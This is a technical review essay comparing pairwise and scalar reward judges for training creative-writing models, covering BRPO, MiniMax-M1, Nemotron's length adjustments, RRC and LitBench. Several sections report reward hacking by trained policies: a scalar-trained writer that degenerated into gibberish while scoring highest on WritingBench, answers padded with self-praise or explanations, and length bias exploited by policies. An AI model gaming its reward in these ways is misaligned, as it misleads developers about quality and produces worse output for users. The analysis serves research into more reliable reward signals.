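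The mean advantage could be further from zero for two other reasons. First, GRPO's advantages sum to zero within every group, but BRPO's do so only on average over many draws, and a single group that passes the filter can have a mean anywhere from −0.5 to +0.5. Second, when the judge assesses a pair several times, an answer must win every vote to get +1, which lowers the average. If two answers are evenly matched and each vote is a coin toss, an answer wins both of two votes only a quarter of the time, so its average advantage is −0.5.

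### What the filter lets through

In the same example, among the groups that pass the filter, the top four stories always get +1 and the bottom four always get −1. The stories in between get +1 or −1 depending on which reference is drawn, and their average reward over the draws falls steadily from +7/9 for the fifth-ranked story to −7/9 for the twelfth. Repeated draws would therefore recover most of the ranking, but in training each group gets only one draw, so the policy has to learn these gradations across many prompts.

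Jia and colleagues also intended the filter to stop the policy from copying superficial features that the judge overvalues, but a story with such a feature can still earn a reward. Suppose one story out of 16 ends with a paragraph of self-praise, and that paragraph makes the story win the judge's comparison with every other story. If BRPO draws that story as the reference, the filter discards the group. If it draws any of the other 15, the self-praising story gets +1 whenever the group survives the filter.

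The filter also lets through groups with random verdicts. If the judge can't tell the stories apart and picks winners at random, about half the stories beat the reference, and the group passes about 98% of the time. A perfectly ranked group passes only 56% of the time. So a group used in the update may have clear differences in quality or none, and the filter favours groups with none. When the team trained the judge, dynamic sampling could use human labels to find informative examples, but BRPO has only the judge's verdicts.

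Training can still work despite random errors in the judge's verdicts if there are enough comparisons. The judge agreed with readers on 57.5% of the cultural and creative writing pairs. At that rate, the answer readers preferred in a pair would receive an average advantage of +0.15 (0.575 minus 0.425), which is small but in the right direction. The rate may well be lower within a rollout group.

### Alternatives to a single binary comparison

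In *ArenaRL*, a later study from another Alibaba team, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) criticize Writing-Zero's signal as coarse and measure the effect of adding comparisons. They trained a model to plan trips, with eight plans per request, and varied only how they used the judge's comparisons to rank the plans. The final score is the share of comparisons that the trained model's plans won against plans by strong commercial models.

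| Method | Comparisons per group of eight | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | none | 16.4% |
| Every plan against one reference | 7 | 27.8% |
| Seeded knockout tournament | 14 | 32.5% |
| Every plan against every other | 28 | 32.9% |

Comparing each plan with a single reference gave about 70% of the improvement from the full set of comparisons, with a quarter of the computation. The knockout tournament closed nearly all of the remaining gap. It first ranks the plans against the reference, then pairs the strongest with the weakest so that good plans don't eliminate each other early.

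The test evaluates BRPO only indirectly. The test's reference was the plan the model produces when it always picks the most probable next token, so it was less likely to be unusually good or bad than the random draw BRPO uses. The ranking also used the size of the judge's scores, which BRPO discards. Both differences probably helped the single-reference method, so BRPO might have done worse. But trips have budgets and timetables, which may make a full ranking more meaningful for plans than for poems.

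The Writing-Zero team later dropped the binary signal. In *Open Rubric System*, Jia and colleagues keep the random reference but use the system's weighted average as the reward, so a narrow win counts for less than a clear one. They also add or subtract a fixed amount for requirements that a program can check, such as a word limit. Even with a single reference per group, the judge in their main training run occupied 128 graphics processors and took 45% of each step's time, more than the policy took to write its answers.

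### Results on two tests

Jia and colleagues evaluated the trained writers on WritingBench, a public benchmark, and on the Writing Testset, their own collection of 211 user requests. A scalar reward model called Eval RM scores the answers to the Writing Testset. The table groups the models by their starting point.

| Model | WritingBench | Writing Testset |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B-Base | 6.89 | 1.23 |
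| Qwen3-32B-Base, scalar judge and GRPO | 8.87 | 2.83 |
| Writing-Zero (pairwise judge and BRPO) | 8.29 | 3.84 |
| Writing-Zero with two votes | 8.35 | 3.86 |
| Writing-SFT | 8.56 | 3.31 |
| Writing-SFT, scalar judge and GRPO | 8.77 | 3.69 |
| Writing-R1 (pairwise judge and BRPO) | 8.68 | 3.93 |
| Qwen3-32B-Instruct | 8.64 | 3.32 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.55 | 3.20 |

On the Writing Testset, pairwise training scores higher from both starting points, by 1.01 points from the base model and by 0.24 from the fine-tuned one. Writing-Zero also scores higher than Qwen3-32B-Instruct, Alibaba's fully post-trained version of the same base model. These results are striking because the pairwise judge agreed with readers less often than the scalar model did. Adding a second vote doubled the number of judgements but barely changed the results.

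WritingBench gives the opposite order. The scalar-trained model scores higher from both starting points, and Writing-Zero scores lower than Writing-SFT, Qwen3-32B-Instruct and DeepSeek-R1. Which kind of training looks better therefore depends on which test is more trustworthy, and both are open to doubt.

Jia and colleagues built Eval RM from preferences over earlier answers to the same 211 requests that it later scored. It therefore draws on direct evidence of what readers liked on those requests, but it may not judge new styles of answer well, and it reflects the preferences of the same company's annotators. It is also a scalar reward model, the kind of judge that the paper criticizes as easy to exploit. No policy was trained against Eval RM, so training did not directly reward exploiting it. Jia and colleagues report that its scores correlate strongly with human judgements, but they give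 no figure.

### The gibberish that scored 8.87

Qwen3-32B-Base trained on the scalar judge's scores got the highest WritingBench score in the table, 8.87, even though its answers had started turning into largely unreadable gibberish early in training. Writing-Zero strikes the score through as a likely product of reward hacking.

*WritingBench* (Wu, Mei and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark of 1,239 requests. Of these, 242 concern literature and art, and the rest cover fields such as finance, law and advertising. A language model writes five criteria for each request. A smaller model with 7 billion parameters, fine-tuned as a critic, then scores the answer from 1 to 10 on each criterion, and the five scores are averaged. The best score in the original paper was DeepSeek-R1's 8.55. Wu and colleagues report that this scoring method agrees with human judgements 83% of the time, compared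 with 65% and 59% for fixed criteria.

That agreement was measured on ordinary answers, which a policy doesn't produce while it is reward hacking. The critic evaluates each answer alone, so it can't compare gibberish with a readable alternative. It also accepts at most 2,048 tokens of input, and the benchmark's requests average 1,546 tokens without the answer. If the limit cuts off long answers, the critic could miss text that becomes incoherent towards the end. Neither explanation has been tested, and the scalar judge and the critic may share a weakness that the policy exploited.

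Wu and colleagues provide another reason to be careful with high scores. They used the critic to select the better half of 24,000 training examples, then fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on that half. Its WritingBench score rose from 7.43 to 8.49, almost level with DeepSeek-R1, a model many times its size. The examples may have taught the model a good deal about writing, but the critic that selected them also scored the model's work on the benchmark.

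Jia and colleagues treat the anomaly as evidence that their Eval RM is harder to hack than WritingBench. Eval RM does rank the collapsed model well below Writing-Zero, but it still gives that model 2.83, more than twice the base model's 1.23 and only 0.37 below DeepSeek-R1. Untrained base models follow requests poorly, so the base model's low score is expected, but a reader would hardly rate largely unreadable text so close to DeepSeek-R1. Either Eval RM also scores this kind of text too high, or the collapse affected only some of the answers.

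The collapse also weakens the comparison between the two kinds of training. The 1.01-point lead shows that BRPO and the pairwise judge avoided the collapse, but not how they would compare with a scalar-trained run that hadn't collapsed, perhaps because its developers stopped it earlier or penalized drift more heavily. Comparing the two models that started from Writing-SFT is fairer, and the lead there is 0.24 points.

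### What human readers preferred

Human readers compared Writing-R1 with two other models on 166 requests.

| Writing-R1 compared with | Better | Same | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing-SFT, its starting point | 47 | 106 | 13 |
| Writing-SFT trained on the scalar judge | 28 | 120 | 18 |

The first row is strong evidence that the training improved the writing, because a split of 47 to 13 among the decided cases would be very unlikely if the two models were equally good. But readers saw no difference on almost two thirds of the requests.

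In the second row, Writing-R1 leads by only 10 requests out of 166, winning 28 and losing 18, with the rest tied. Excluding ties, a fair coin would produce a split at least this uneven about 18% of the time (two-sided sign test). The readers' choices are therefore compatible with either a small advantage for the pairwise judge or none, so they don't support Jia and colleagues' description of the result as superior performance.

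The team reports no human comparison for Writing-Zero. Its lead over its scalar-trained counterpart is the largest in the paper, and the evidence for that lead consists of automatic scores and the team's remark about gibberish.

### Shorter answers with fewer explanations

The paper's best evidence on length bias and over-explanation comes from an internal creative-writing test. Jia and colleagues give the mean length of each model's answers and of the redundant explanations in them, but don't state the unit. The last two columns here are calculated from their figures.

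| Model | Answer | Explanation | Rest of the answer | Explanation as a share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B-Base, scalar judge and GRPO | 1,872 | 417 | 1,455 | 22% |
| Writing-Zero | 1,292 | 58 | 1,234 | 4% |
| Writing-SFT | 1,251 | 125 | 1,126 | 10% |

The scalar-trained model's answers are 580 units longer than Writing-Zero's. Explanations account for 359 of those units, or about 62%, and the remaining 221 come from longer stories, cards and messages. With every explanation deleted, the scalar-trained model's answers would still be 18% longer than Writing-Zero's.

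Writing-Zero's output also contains less self-explanation than that of Writing-SFT, which had been fine-tuned but had no reinforcement learning in this experiment. This is a good sign, because it means Writing-Zero's figure isn't low only in comparison with a model that had gone wrong. The scalar judge apparently encouraged explanations, but the table leaves out the untrained Qwen3-32B-Base, so we can't tell whether the pairwise judge discouraged them or just didn't encourage them.

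The figures are also hard to reconcile with the report of gibberish. An average of 417 units of explanation in the scalar-trained model's answers implies that much of the text was still coherent enough to classify. Jia and colleagues may have measured an earlier version of the model, or the unreadable answers may have been a minority. They don't describe how they separated explanations from the rest of the text.

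### The farewell card

The paper's appendix shows how Writing-R1 and the scalar-trained model with the same starting point answered three requests. Neither model is Writing-Zero, so the examples supplement the measurements but don't illustrate them.

In the first request, a user asks for the text of a farewell card for a cat of 15 years. The scalar-trained model writes four cards in different styles, followed by four design notes. Writing-R1 writes a single card, a poem about the cat curled up among the pages of a book and purring late at night. It then adds five design notes, though someone who has just lost a cat has no use for such notes. One explains that the phrase "fifteen years" stresses the length of the companionship. The fifth says that the card closes by calling the cat's existence a miracle, but that line comes a stanza before the end.

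The second request is for a caption to a photograph taken on the Spanish Steps, paying tribute to the film *Roman Holiday* without quoting its dialogue. The scalar-trained model offers five captions, analyses each one and then summarises its approach. One of its notes wrongly states that using the words "Roman holiday" in a caption avoids the film's title. Writing-R1 gives one main caption with three points of analysis, plus an alternative with a short comment.

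The explanation disappears only in the third example, where the user wants to send a message to a friend after a breakup, with food as a metaphor for comfort. The scalar-trained model follows its message with an analysis of the metaphors and praise for their emotional intelligence, while Writing-R1 writes only the message. Pairwise training seems to have made the padding shorter and less frequent in these examples, but two of Writing-R1's three answers still contain it. Three examples chosen for an appendix can't show how typical this is, and the length measurements don't include Writing-R1.

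The way BRPO works can explain why the notes persist. If all 16 cards in a group end with design notes, the reference has them too, and no card gains or loses by including them. The policy can learn to drop the notes only when some cards lack them and the judge prefers those cards. Writing-R1 started from Writing-SFT, which already tended to explain its own writing, so its training may have included few such contrasts. Writing-Zero started from a model without that fine-tuning.

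### Was it the judge or the algorithm?

The scalar-trained models used GRPO and the pairwise-trained ones used BRPO, so every comparison between them changes both the reward model and the training algorithm. BRPO limits each advantage to +1 or −1 and drops lopsided groups, and either feature could make training more stable regardless of which judge supplies the verdicts. GRPO lets one answer with an extreme score dominate its group, which might have contributed to the scalar-trained model's decline into gibberish.

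A simple experiment would have separated the effects. The team could have scored each answer with the scalar model, picked one at random as the reference, and given +1 to every answer with a higher score and −1 to the rest. This is BRPO with a scalar judge, and it would have taken much less compute than training Writing-Zero because it needs no critiques. If the resulting model's writing had also stayed readable and concise, that would have been mostly due to the algorithm.

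In ArenaRL, Zhang and colleagues later filled part of the gap by using the same judge models and criteria both to score answers one at a time for GRPO and to compare them in pairs for their knockout tournament. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on 10,000 writing requests, then trained it with each method on another 10,000. Averaged over three writing benchmarks, including WritingBench, the fine-tuned model scored 72.2 out of 100, GRPO raised it to 73.6, and the tournament raised it to 80.3. Since the judge stayed the same, the tournament's larger gain must come from comparing answers and from the way it turns comparisons into advantages. However, language models graded all three benchmarks, so there is still a risk of a misleadingly high score like the earlier 8.87.

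In *Open Rubric System*, Jia and colleagues address the confound more directly, though for a general assistant and not specifically for a creative writer. They kept the starting model and training data fixed and changed only the source of the reward. Training with a scalar reward model gave an average score of 68.4 on five public tests. Replacing it with a generative judge, a language model that followed written guidelines and scored answers one at a time, raised the average by 1.0 point to 69.4. Having the same judge compare answers in pairs added another 1.9 points, for an average of 71.3. Most of the gain came from JudgeMark-v2, a test of how well a model judges writing, where the score rose from 43.8 to 54.4. On EQ-Bench, a test of emotional intelligence, the scalar-trained model stayed a point ahead.

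## Length bias in large-scale training: MiniMax-M1 and Nemotron 3 Nano

Writing models trained with Jia and colleagues' pairwise judge gave shorter answers than those trained with the scalar judge, even though BRPO takes no account of length. But two companies that trained general-purpose models with judges that also compare answers and write critiques had trouble with growing outputs, and both had to intervene. MiniMax's judge favoured longer answers, while most of the growth at NVIDIA was in text that the judge never saw. Most of the evidence from both companies concerns general chat, and little of it concerns writing.

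### Win, tie or loss against a reference answer

*MiniMax-M1* (2025) describes a 456-billion-parameter reasoning model from the Chinese company MiniMax. Its reinforcement learning began with maths, logic and programming tasks that rules can check. MiniMax then gradually mixed in about 25,000 general examples, including creative writing and other requests with no correct answer.

MiniMax paired each of these open-ended requests with a reference answer. Several models wrote candidate answers, and after a quality check, the judge helped choose among them in a Swiss-system tournament, which repeatedly matches candidates with similar records. During training, the judge compared the policy's answers with the reference and scored them 1 if better, 0 if similar and −1 if worse. Rules separately checked any constraints in the request, such as a word limit.

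MiniMax's training algorithm standardizes rewards within the rollout group, as GRPO does. Suppose 12 of 16 stories beat the reference and get a reward of +1, while 4 lose and get −1. The mean reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation about 0.87, so each winner gets an advantage of +0.58 and each loser −1.73. If all 16 win, every advantage is zero. Jia and colleagues rejected older references because of a similar loss of signal. A fixed reference should limit what the policy can gain from length, since extra length brings no advantage once every answer wins. MiniMax had a length problem anyway, perhaps because its references were hard to beat consistently.

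### Why offline fixes fell short

MiniMax found that its generative judges preferred longer outputs to shorter ones that may have been better, regardless of the quality of the reasoning. The company had tested the judge against blind human preferences and selected training data for consistency, including whether verdicts stayed the same when the two answers swapped places. But consistency doesn't prevent length bias, because a judge that always picks the longer answer gives the same verdict in either order.

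The company then tried to fix the bias before training the policy. It trained the judge on answers that varied more in length, source and quality, added adversarial examples designed to expose the judge's weaknesses, and refined the judge's architecture. These measures often failed to prevent length bias once reinforcement learning began.

MiniMax doesn't analyse the failure, but a likely cause is that the policy soon wrote answers unlike those used to correct the judge. A judge might compare stories of 300 and 600 words fairly and still overrate one of 2,000.

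MiniMax therefore monitored length throughout training, using metrics to detect when outputs grew longer and earned more reward without any improvement in task success or depth of reasoning. When this happened, the team immediately recalibrated the judge. It also reshaped, clipped and normalized the rewards to reduce the influence of extreme values on the policy.

This kind of monitoring is harder for fiction than for maths, where a developer can check whether longer answers are more often correct. For short stories, the developer needs human readers or a second judge, which may share the first judge's bias. MiniMax gives no figures for the size of the bias, the number of recalibrations or their effect. Its main benchmarks cover areas such as maths, programming and factual knowledge, but not creative writing. The report is therefore better evidence that the bias existed than that the remedy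 worked.

The training update, as well as the judge, can cause long, bad outputs. As MiniMax raised the output limit from 40,000 to 80,000 tokens, the later parts of some outputs became garbled. The company found that unsuccessful answers grew faster than successful ones and often reached the limit first, so large negative updates built up on the final stretches of text. A similar effect may have contributed to the gibberish from Jia and colleagues' scalar-trained writer, since its training also used GRPO.

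### Comparing sixteen answers in a circle

*Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes a model with 31.6 billion parameters, about 3.2 billion of them active at a time. Its judge is a much larger Qwen3 reasoning model, with 235 billion parameters, that NVIDIA trained on human preferences between chat answers and on synthetic safety data. The judge reads a conversation and two candidate answers and reasons about the strengths and weaknesses of both. It then scores each answer from 1 to 5 for helpfulness and ranks the pair on a scale from 1 (the first is far better) to 6 (the second is far better).

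NVIDIA trained the judge with GRPO, using the reward

$$R = -10\,I_{\text{format}} - |P_{h1}-G_{h1}| - |P_{h2}-G_{h2}| - |P_r-G_r|$$

$P$ is the judge's numbers and $G$ is the labels, with $h1$ and $h2$ for the two helpfulness scores and $r$ for the ranking. $I_{\text{format}}$ is 1 if the output breaks the required format and 0 otherwise. Suppose the labels score the answers 4 and 3, with a ranking of 3, and the judge scores them 5 and 2, with a ranking of 1. The judge has picked the right winner, but its reward is −1 − 1 − 2 = −4 because it exaggerated the difference. Writing-Zero's judge would have received the full reward for the same two scores. NVIDIA's reward therefore encourages the judge to keep the gaps between its scores in proportion, which makes those gaps safer to use as rewards.

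The policy writes 16 answers to each prompt. NVIDIA compares each answer with the next, and the last with the first, which takes 16 calls to the judge instead of the 120 needed to compare every pair. Each answer appears once in first position and once in second, which reduces the effect of position bias.

Counting wins would work badly in a circle. The 14th-best story would win both its comparisons if it sat between the 15th and 16th, while the second-best would win only one if it sat next to the best. NVIDIA avoids this by averaging each answer's two helpfulness scores to get its base reward. The ranking matters only when the two scores in a comparison are equal. For example, if both answers score 4 and the ranking is 3, the scores become 4.5 and 3.5. Neighbours may still affect the reward, because the judge might score an ordinary story more generously beside a poor one.

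### Length the judge never saw

When NVIDIA trained on the base reward alone, the policy's responses could grow rapidly. The company argues that this was not reward hacking, because most of the growth was in the reasoning before the answer, and the judge reads only the answer. The extra reasoning may well have improved the answers, but NVIDIA considered much of it redundant, since chat requests seldom need as much thought as maths or programming. The growth in Nano's responses is therefore weak evidence of length bias in the judge.

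NVIDIA nevertheless adjusts the reward for the length of the answer as well as the reasoning. For an answer of length $\ell_i$, it first calculates

$$w_i = 1 - \frac{\ell_i - \ell_{\min}}{\ell_{\max} - \ell_{\min}}$$

where $\ell_{\min}$ and $\ell_{\max}$ are the shortest and longest lengths in the group. It then subtracts the group's average $w$, multiplies by 0.5 and adds the result to the base reward. The reasoning gets a separate adjustment of the same kind.

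For example, four farewell cards of 40, 60, 80 and 120 words have $w$ values of 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0, which average 0.56. The adjustments for answer length are +0.22, +0.09, −0.03 and −0.28. They add up to zero, so the group's average reward stays the same. The formula compares answers only with others to the same prompt, so it doesn't penalize a long story for being longer than a haiku.

The formula can penalize small differences in length as heavily as large ones. Cards of 40, 41, 42 and 44 words get the same four adjustments as the cards above, so 4 extra words lower the score as much as 80 did. Those 4 words could be the best line in a poem or a card.

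NVIDIA also adds two bonuses of 0.5, one for the response with the shortest reasoning and one for the response with the shortest answer. To keep short but poor answers from earning them, a response qualifies only if its base reward is at or above the group's 80th percentile. Together, the adjustments and bonuses can raise a response that is shortest in both respects by 2 points relative to one that is longest in both, so the shortest response could overtake the longest even if their base rewards were 4 and the maximum of 5, respectively.

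The company reports that verbosity fell by 30% during training without a loss of accuracy. That figure doesn't separate reasoning from answers, so the text users read may have shrunk by much less or much more.

Arena-Hard-V2, one of the benchmarks NVIDIA used, has a creative-writing section, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. Nano scored 63.2 there, behind the 66.0 of Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, a model of similar size. On the benchmark's hard prompts, Nano led 72.1 to 49.6. The scores show that a large lead in general chat need not extend to writing, but the models differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of the judge or the length adjustment.

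### Checking length within each prompt

NVIDIA's decision to correct length within each group looks sensible in light of *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026). The paper tested a correction that estimates how reward changes with length and subtracts that effect. On AlpacaEval, a set of general chat prompts, the correction lowered the correlation between reward and length across all answers from 0.316 to 0.037.

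Within individual prompts, however, the correlation became stronger for three of the four reward models, now in favour of shorter answers. On a set of school maths problems, it became stronger for all four, in favour of longer answers. GRPO learns only from differences between answers to the same prompt, so a developer who monitors only the overall correlation could miss the within-prompt correlation that affects training. The experiment selected among finished answers and did not train a policy, so the effect on training is still an inference.

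Other methods build length into the comparison itself. *SERL* (2025) counts only comparisons between answers of similar length, and rewards shorter winners more. *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation* (2026) covers subjective tasks such as role-play, which are closer to fiction than most chat requests. Its judge compares each pair in both orders, and the shortest of the winning answers gets the largest reward. Under this rule, a losing answer gains nothing from being short, whereas Nano's formula slightly raises the reward for every answer of below-average length.

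### NVIDIA's later judges

*Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reuses Nemotron 3 Nano's judge training method, length adjustment and bonuses. In *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), the judge follows written principles, which let NVIDIA guide the model's behaviour on subjects such as safety. That judge supplied rewards throughout reinforcement learning, alongside the checkable tasks, and in a final stage of its own.

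By October 2026, NVIDIA had dropped the circular comparisons. In *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), the judge compares every answer with one from Google's Gemma 4 31B, and the reward is the average of the judge's scores on separate criteria. A group of 16 still needs 16 comparisons. The method resembles MiniMax's fixed reference, but graded scores can still distinguish between answers that all beat the reference. NVIDIA kept a small penalty for long reasoning by the policy. It also trained the judge to reason more briefly, which made training substantially faster. It evaluated the results on an internal chat benchmark and reports no direct comparison between the circular method and the fixed reference.

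### Turning rankings into rewards

NVIDIA's judges produce scores, but many pairwise judges only name a winner, and developers often use the probability of the winning token as the reward. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *RRC* that this wastes much of a generative judge's ability, because the verdict is usually almost certain once the critique is written. In a pointwise judge they trained, 88% of the probabilities were below 0.1 or above 0.9, so two stories may both get a reward of nearly 1 even if one is clearly better.

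Their alternative, *ranking-based reward construction* (RRC), uses only the ranking of the answers. In its first version, the judge compares every answer in the group with every other, and each win adds 0.1 to an answer's reward. GRPO then turns these rewards into advantages as usual.

When the judge votes several times on each pair and its verdicts form a cycle, RRC accepts the most lopsided results first and drops any later result that contradicts them. Suppose story A beats B by 7 votes to 1, B beats C by 6 to 2, and C beats A by 5 to 3. The first two results put the stories in the order A, B, C, so RRC ignores C's win over A. Without this step, scores on AlpacaEval2 fell by 0.6 points with a 3-billion-parameter judge and by 1.9 points with an 8-billion-parameter judge.

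In the second version, the judge compares each answer with a fixed set of *anchors*, answers written in advance by a frozen model, and the reward again depends on the number of wins. Wang and colleagues present this version as requiring less computation for large groups, but that depends on the number of anchors, and they used eight for groups of eight answers. The table gives the number of comparisons per group, counting one vote per comparison. It includes a method that holds three knockout tournaments in shuffled order, which *RankBuffer* (2026) tests alongside RRC.

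| Method | Group of 8 | Group of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| One reference answer | 8 | 16 |
| Circle | 8 | 16 |
| Three knockout tournaments | 21 | 45 |
| Every pair | 28 | 120 |
| Eight anchors | 64 | 128 |

For a group of eight, using anchors reduces the number of comparisons only if there are three anchors or fewer. Yet Wang and colleagues report a shorter training time with eight anchors than with comparing every pair. Writing the anchors in advance doesn't explain this, because the judge still makes 64 comparisons per group.

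They trained Llama 3.1 8B on general requests, using judges of the same size, and tested it on three chat benchmarks.

| Source of the reward | AlpacaEval2 | ArenaHardV2 | WildBench | Training hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 27.4 | 6.4 | 46.6 | – |
| Scalar judge | 33.2 | 7.4 | 49.8 | 8.2 |
| Generative judge, token probability | 35.8 | 7.8 | 48.3 | 10.5 |
| Generative judge, every pair | 38.7 | 9.0 | 56.6 | 13.2 |
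| Generative judge, eight anchors | 39.4 | 11.0 | 58.1 | 10.6 |
| Generative judge, eight anchors and eight votes | 41.3 | 11.2 | 59.8 | 11.8 |

The ranking methods beat token probabilities on all three benchmarks, and extra judging alone doesn't explain the gain. In a test with smaller judges and an equal number of queries, the two ranking methods scored 36.4 and 35.8 on AlpacaEval2, compared with 32.8 for majority voting and 30.1 for averaging token probabilities.

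The comparison with the scalar judge is less clear. Both judges learned from the same 40,500 preferences, but the generative one also saw people's written reasons for their choices. Wang and colleagues also don't report a run that used ranks of the scalar judge's scores as rewards. As with BRPO, part of the benefit may come from how the method converts verdicts into advantages, regardless of the judge.

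Wang and colleagues also claim that the number of wins reflects how much better one answer is than another. This is only partly true when the judge compares every pair. In a ranking of eight stories without ties, the win counts are always 7, 6, 5 and so on down to 0. After GRPO standardizes these counts, the best story gets +1.53 and the worst −1.53, whether the stories are nearly identical or very different. With anchors, similar stories can beat the same opponents and receive the same reward, which may be one reason the anchor version did slightly better.

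RRC has no length adjustment. The AlpacaEval2 scores are length-controlled, meaning the benchmark tries to remove any advantage longer answers have with its evaluator, so length alone probably doesn't explain the gain there. But the scores don't show whether the policy's answers got longer during training.

The paper's benchmarks test chat, knowledge and maths. Its only evidence on writing comes from one prompt, which asks for a rock song that compares compassion to an old stone bridge, with alternating rhymes and no stock phrases. Wang and colleagues consider their model's song more structured and truer to the idea than the baseline's. The printed outputs of both models include remarks on how well the song meets the request, though these may be part of the reasoning rather than the final answer.

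## LitBench: when written reasoning lowered accuracy

Jia and colleagues trained their scalar judge on 200,000 preference pairs and their generative judge on 10,000, so their accuracy figures couldn't show which type of judge assesses writing better. Fein, Russo and colleagues (2026) at Stanford made a fairer comparison in *LitBench*. They collected pairs of human-written stories from Reddit and trained scalar, verdict-only and critique-first judges on the same 43,827 pairs. On 2,480 other pairs, the scalar and verdict-only judges each picked the more popular story about 78% of the time, and the critique-first judge picked it 72% of the time.

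### From upvotes to preference pairs

The stories come from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where users reply to prompts with stories that readers can upvote. One prompt asks for a story of at most 50 words with a twist ending. In the winning reply, a singer pulls back the velvet curtains, performs to thunderous applause, then opens the microphone and pours out her shampoo. In the losing reply, Satan finally defeats God and smears his blood on the walls of an asylum.

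The label for these two stories comes from their vote counts, not from readers comparing them directly. Those counts depend on chance and timing as well as on the writing, so Fein and colleagues filtered the data heavily. They dropped stories with fewer than 10 upvotes because small counts are noisy, stories of fewer than 50 words because they are too short to represent fiction, and stories of more than 2,048 tokens.

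The next two filters apply to the pairs. The winner's lead had to be at least 25% of its own votes, so a story with 10 votes could lose only to one with 14 or more. The winner also had to be the later of the two stories, a rule borrowed from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, which consists mostly of Reddit questions and answers. Early replies tend to collect more votes because more people see them, so an early story that beats a late one by 200 votes to 100 may just have had more readers. If the late story wins by the same margin, it does so despite that disadvantage, which is better evidence that readers preferred it.

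After these steps, the winner was the longer story in 65.25% of pairs, so a judge could have scored 65% by counting words. Fein and colleagues grouped the pairs by difference in length and discarded some until winners were shorter as often as they were longer. This removed the advantage longer stories had, whether it came from a bias towards length or a real preference for more developed stories.

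The training stories date from before 2023 and the test stories from January 2023 onwards, so the two sets don't overlap. The test stories average 550 words. The 2,480 test pairs contain only 3,543 different stories, so many stories appear in more than one pair. *EnGRICH* (2026), a later paper on training judges with human critiques, notes that the released test file also repeats some comparisons. The test therefore provides somewhat less independent evidence than 2,480 pairs without repeats would.

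### What the filters changed

To check whether the filters helped, Fein and colleagues trained a scalar judge with 1 billion parameters on less carefully filtered data. Accuracy on the LitBench test levelled off at about 65% with 395,000 pairs that met the vote requirements but were not filtered by posting time. It levelled off at about 70% with 1.03 million pairs that followed the timing rule but were not pruned for length, and the judge picked the longer story in most cases. The fully filtered set was far smaller than either, but training on it gave higher accuracy.

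A judge with a strong length bias could still reach 70% accuracy on a test designed so that length doesn't predict the winner, and a developer who looked only at accuracy would miss the bias. Suppose the judge is right on 95% of the pairs where the longer story wins and 45% of those where the shorter story wins. Its overall accuracy is 70%, but it picks the longer story 75% of the time.

Length pruning may not explain the whole difference, because the million-pair set apparently also lacked the 10-vote minimum. The test set had also gone through the same filters as the full training set, which favours judges trained on that set. Still, LitBench's filters use only votes, dates and lengths, so they avoid one weakness of Jia and colleagues' filter, which relied on a scalar model's scores and could pass on that model's biases.

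### Three kinds of judge on the same stories

Fein and colleagues compared their trained judges with language models not trained on the dataset. They wrote six prompts with different criteria for the untrained models, tested them on 500 training pairs and kept the most accurate prompt for each model family. Each untrained model was given every pair in both orders and explained its reasoning before choosing. The table shows the results for the trained judges and some of the untrained models.

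| Judge | Trained on LitBench | Writes reasons first | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar judge (Llama, 8B) | Yes | No | 78% |
| Verdict-only judge (Qwen, 7B) | Yes | No | About 78% |
| Critique-first judge | Yes | Yes | 72% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | No | Yes | 73.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | No | Yes | 71.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | No | Yes | 70.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | No | Yes | 65.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | No | Yes | 59.9% |
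| Llama 3.1 8B | No | Yes | 58.1% |

Training on the forum's preferences let a scalar judge with 8 billion parameters beat every commercial model in the comparison, despite being much smaller. A Llama model of the same size without that training was right 58.1% of the time. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet dates from early 2025, so its 73% accuracy doesn't show how well today's models would do.

The scalar judge scored slightly higher than the verdict-only judge, but either score could vary by more than 1.5 points by chance. The critique-first judge scored about 6 points below both, a gap too large for chance to explain. Mahan and colleagues had found almost no difference between the three kinds of judge after training them on general instructions, so either stories are a special case or something about LitBench's training put the critique-first judge at a disadvantage.

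The untrained models all wrote an explanation before giving a verdict. Fein and colleagues report no scores for the same models giving only a verdict, so the table doesn't show whether reasoning helped or hurt them.

### Copying GPT-4.1's reasons

The critique-first judge learned by *distillation*, in which a smaller model trains on text written by a larger one. GPT-4.1 wrote rationales for the story pairs, and the team fine-tuned the judge to write a rationale and then a verdict. In the test, the judge wrote one rationale per pair, always choosing the most probable next token.

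Fein and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning, though useful in maths and programming, adds noise when a model judges stories. Another possibility is that imitating GPT-4.1 limited the reasoning judge's accuracy. GPT-4.1 was right on only 70.2% of the test pairs, and the judge trained to imitate it scored 72%. The verdict-only judge was trained directly on the votes, so it would not have had this limit.

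LitBench doesn't specify whether GPT-4.1's prompt included the winning story when it wrote the rationales. If it didn't, roughly three in ten rationales probably argued for the less popular story, unless the team removed those. If it did, GPT-4.1 could write reasons to fit the answer. The judge has to write its reasons without being given the answer, so it may have learned to sound convincing without learning how to choose between stories.

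Distillation may also have put too little weight on the verdict. Standard supervised fine-tuning weights every token equally in the loss, so if a rationale has 200 tokens and the verdict has one, the verdict makes up about half a percent of the loss terms. The judge is therefore trained mostly to reproduce GPT-4.1's wording, while a verdict-only judge is trained only on the choice.

Fein and colleagues didn't try reinforcement learning, which would have let the judge develop its own reasoning. The choice of training method could make a large difference. When Raychev and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter judge on stories from the same dataset, using another model's preferences as labels, distillation gave 64.7% accuracy and GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, gave 83.2%. LitBench also leaves open whether sampling several critiques and taking a majority vote would have helped its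 judge.

The critique-first judge's accuracy rose steadily with model size, reaching 74%, whereas the verdict-only judge was almost as accurate with 1 or 1.5 billion parameters as with 7 or 8 billion. Larger models may write critiques that are more useful for reaching a verdict. The experiment stopped at about 8 billion parameters, so it's unclear whether the critique-first judge would catch up at larger sizes.

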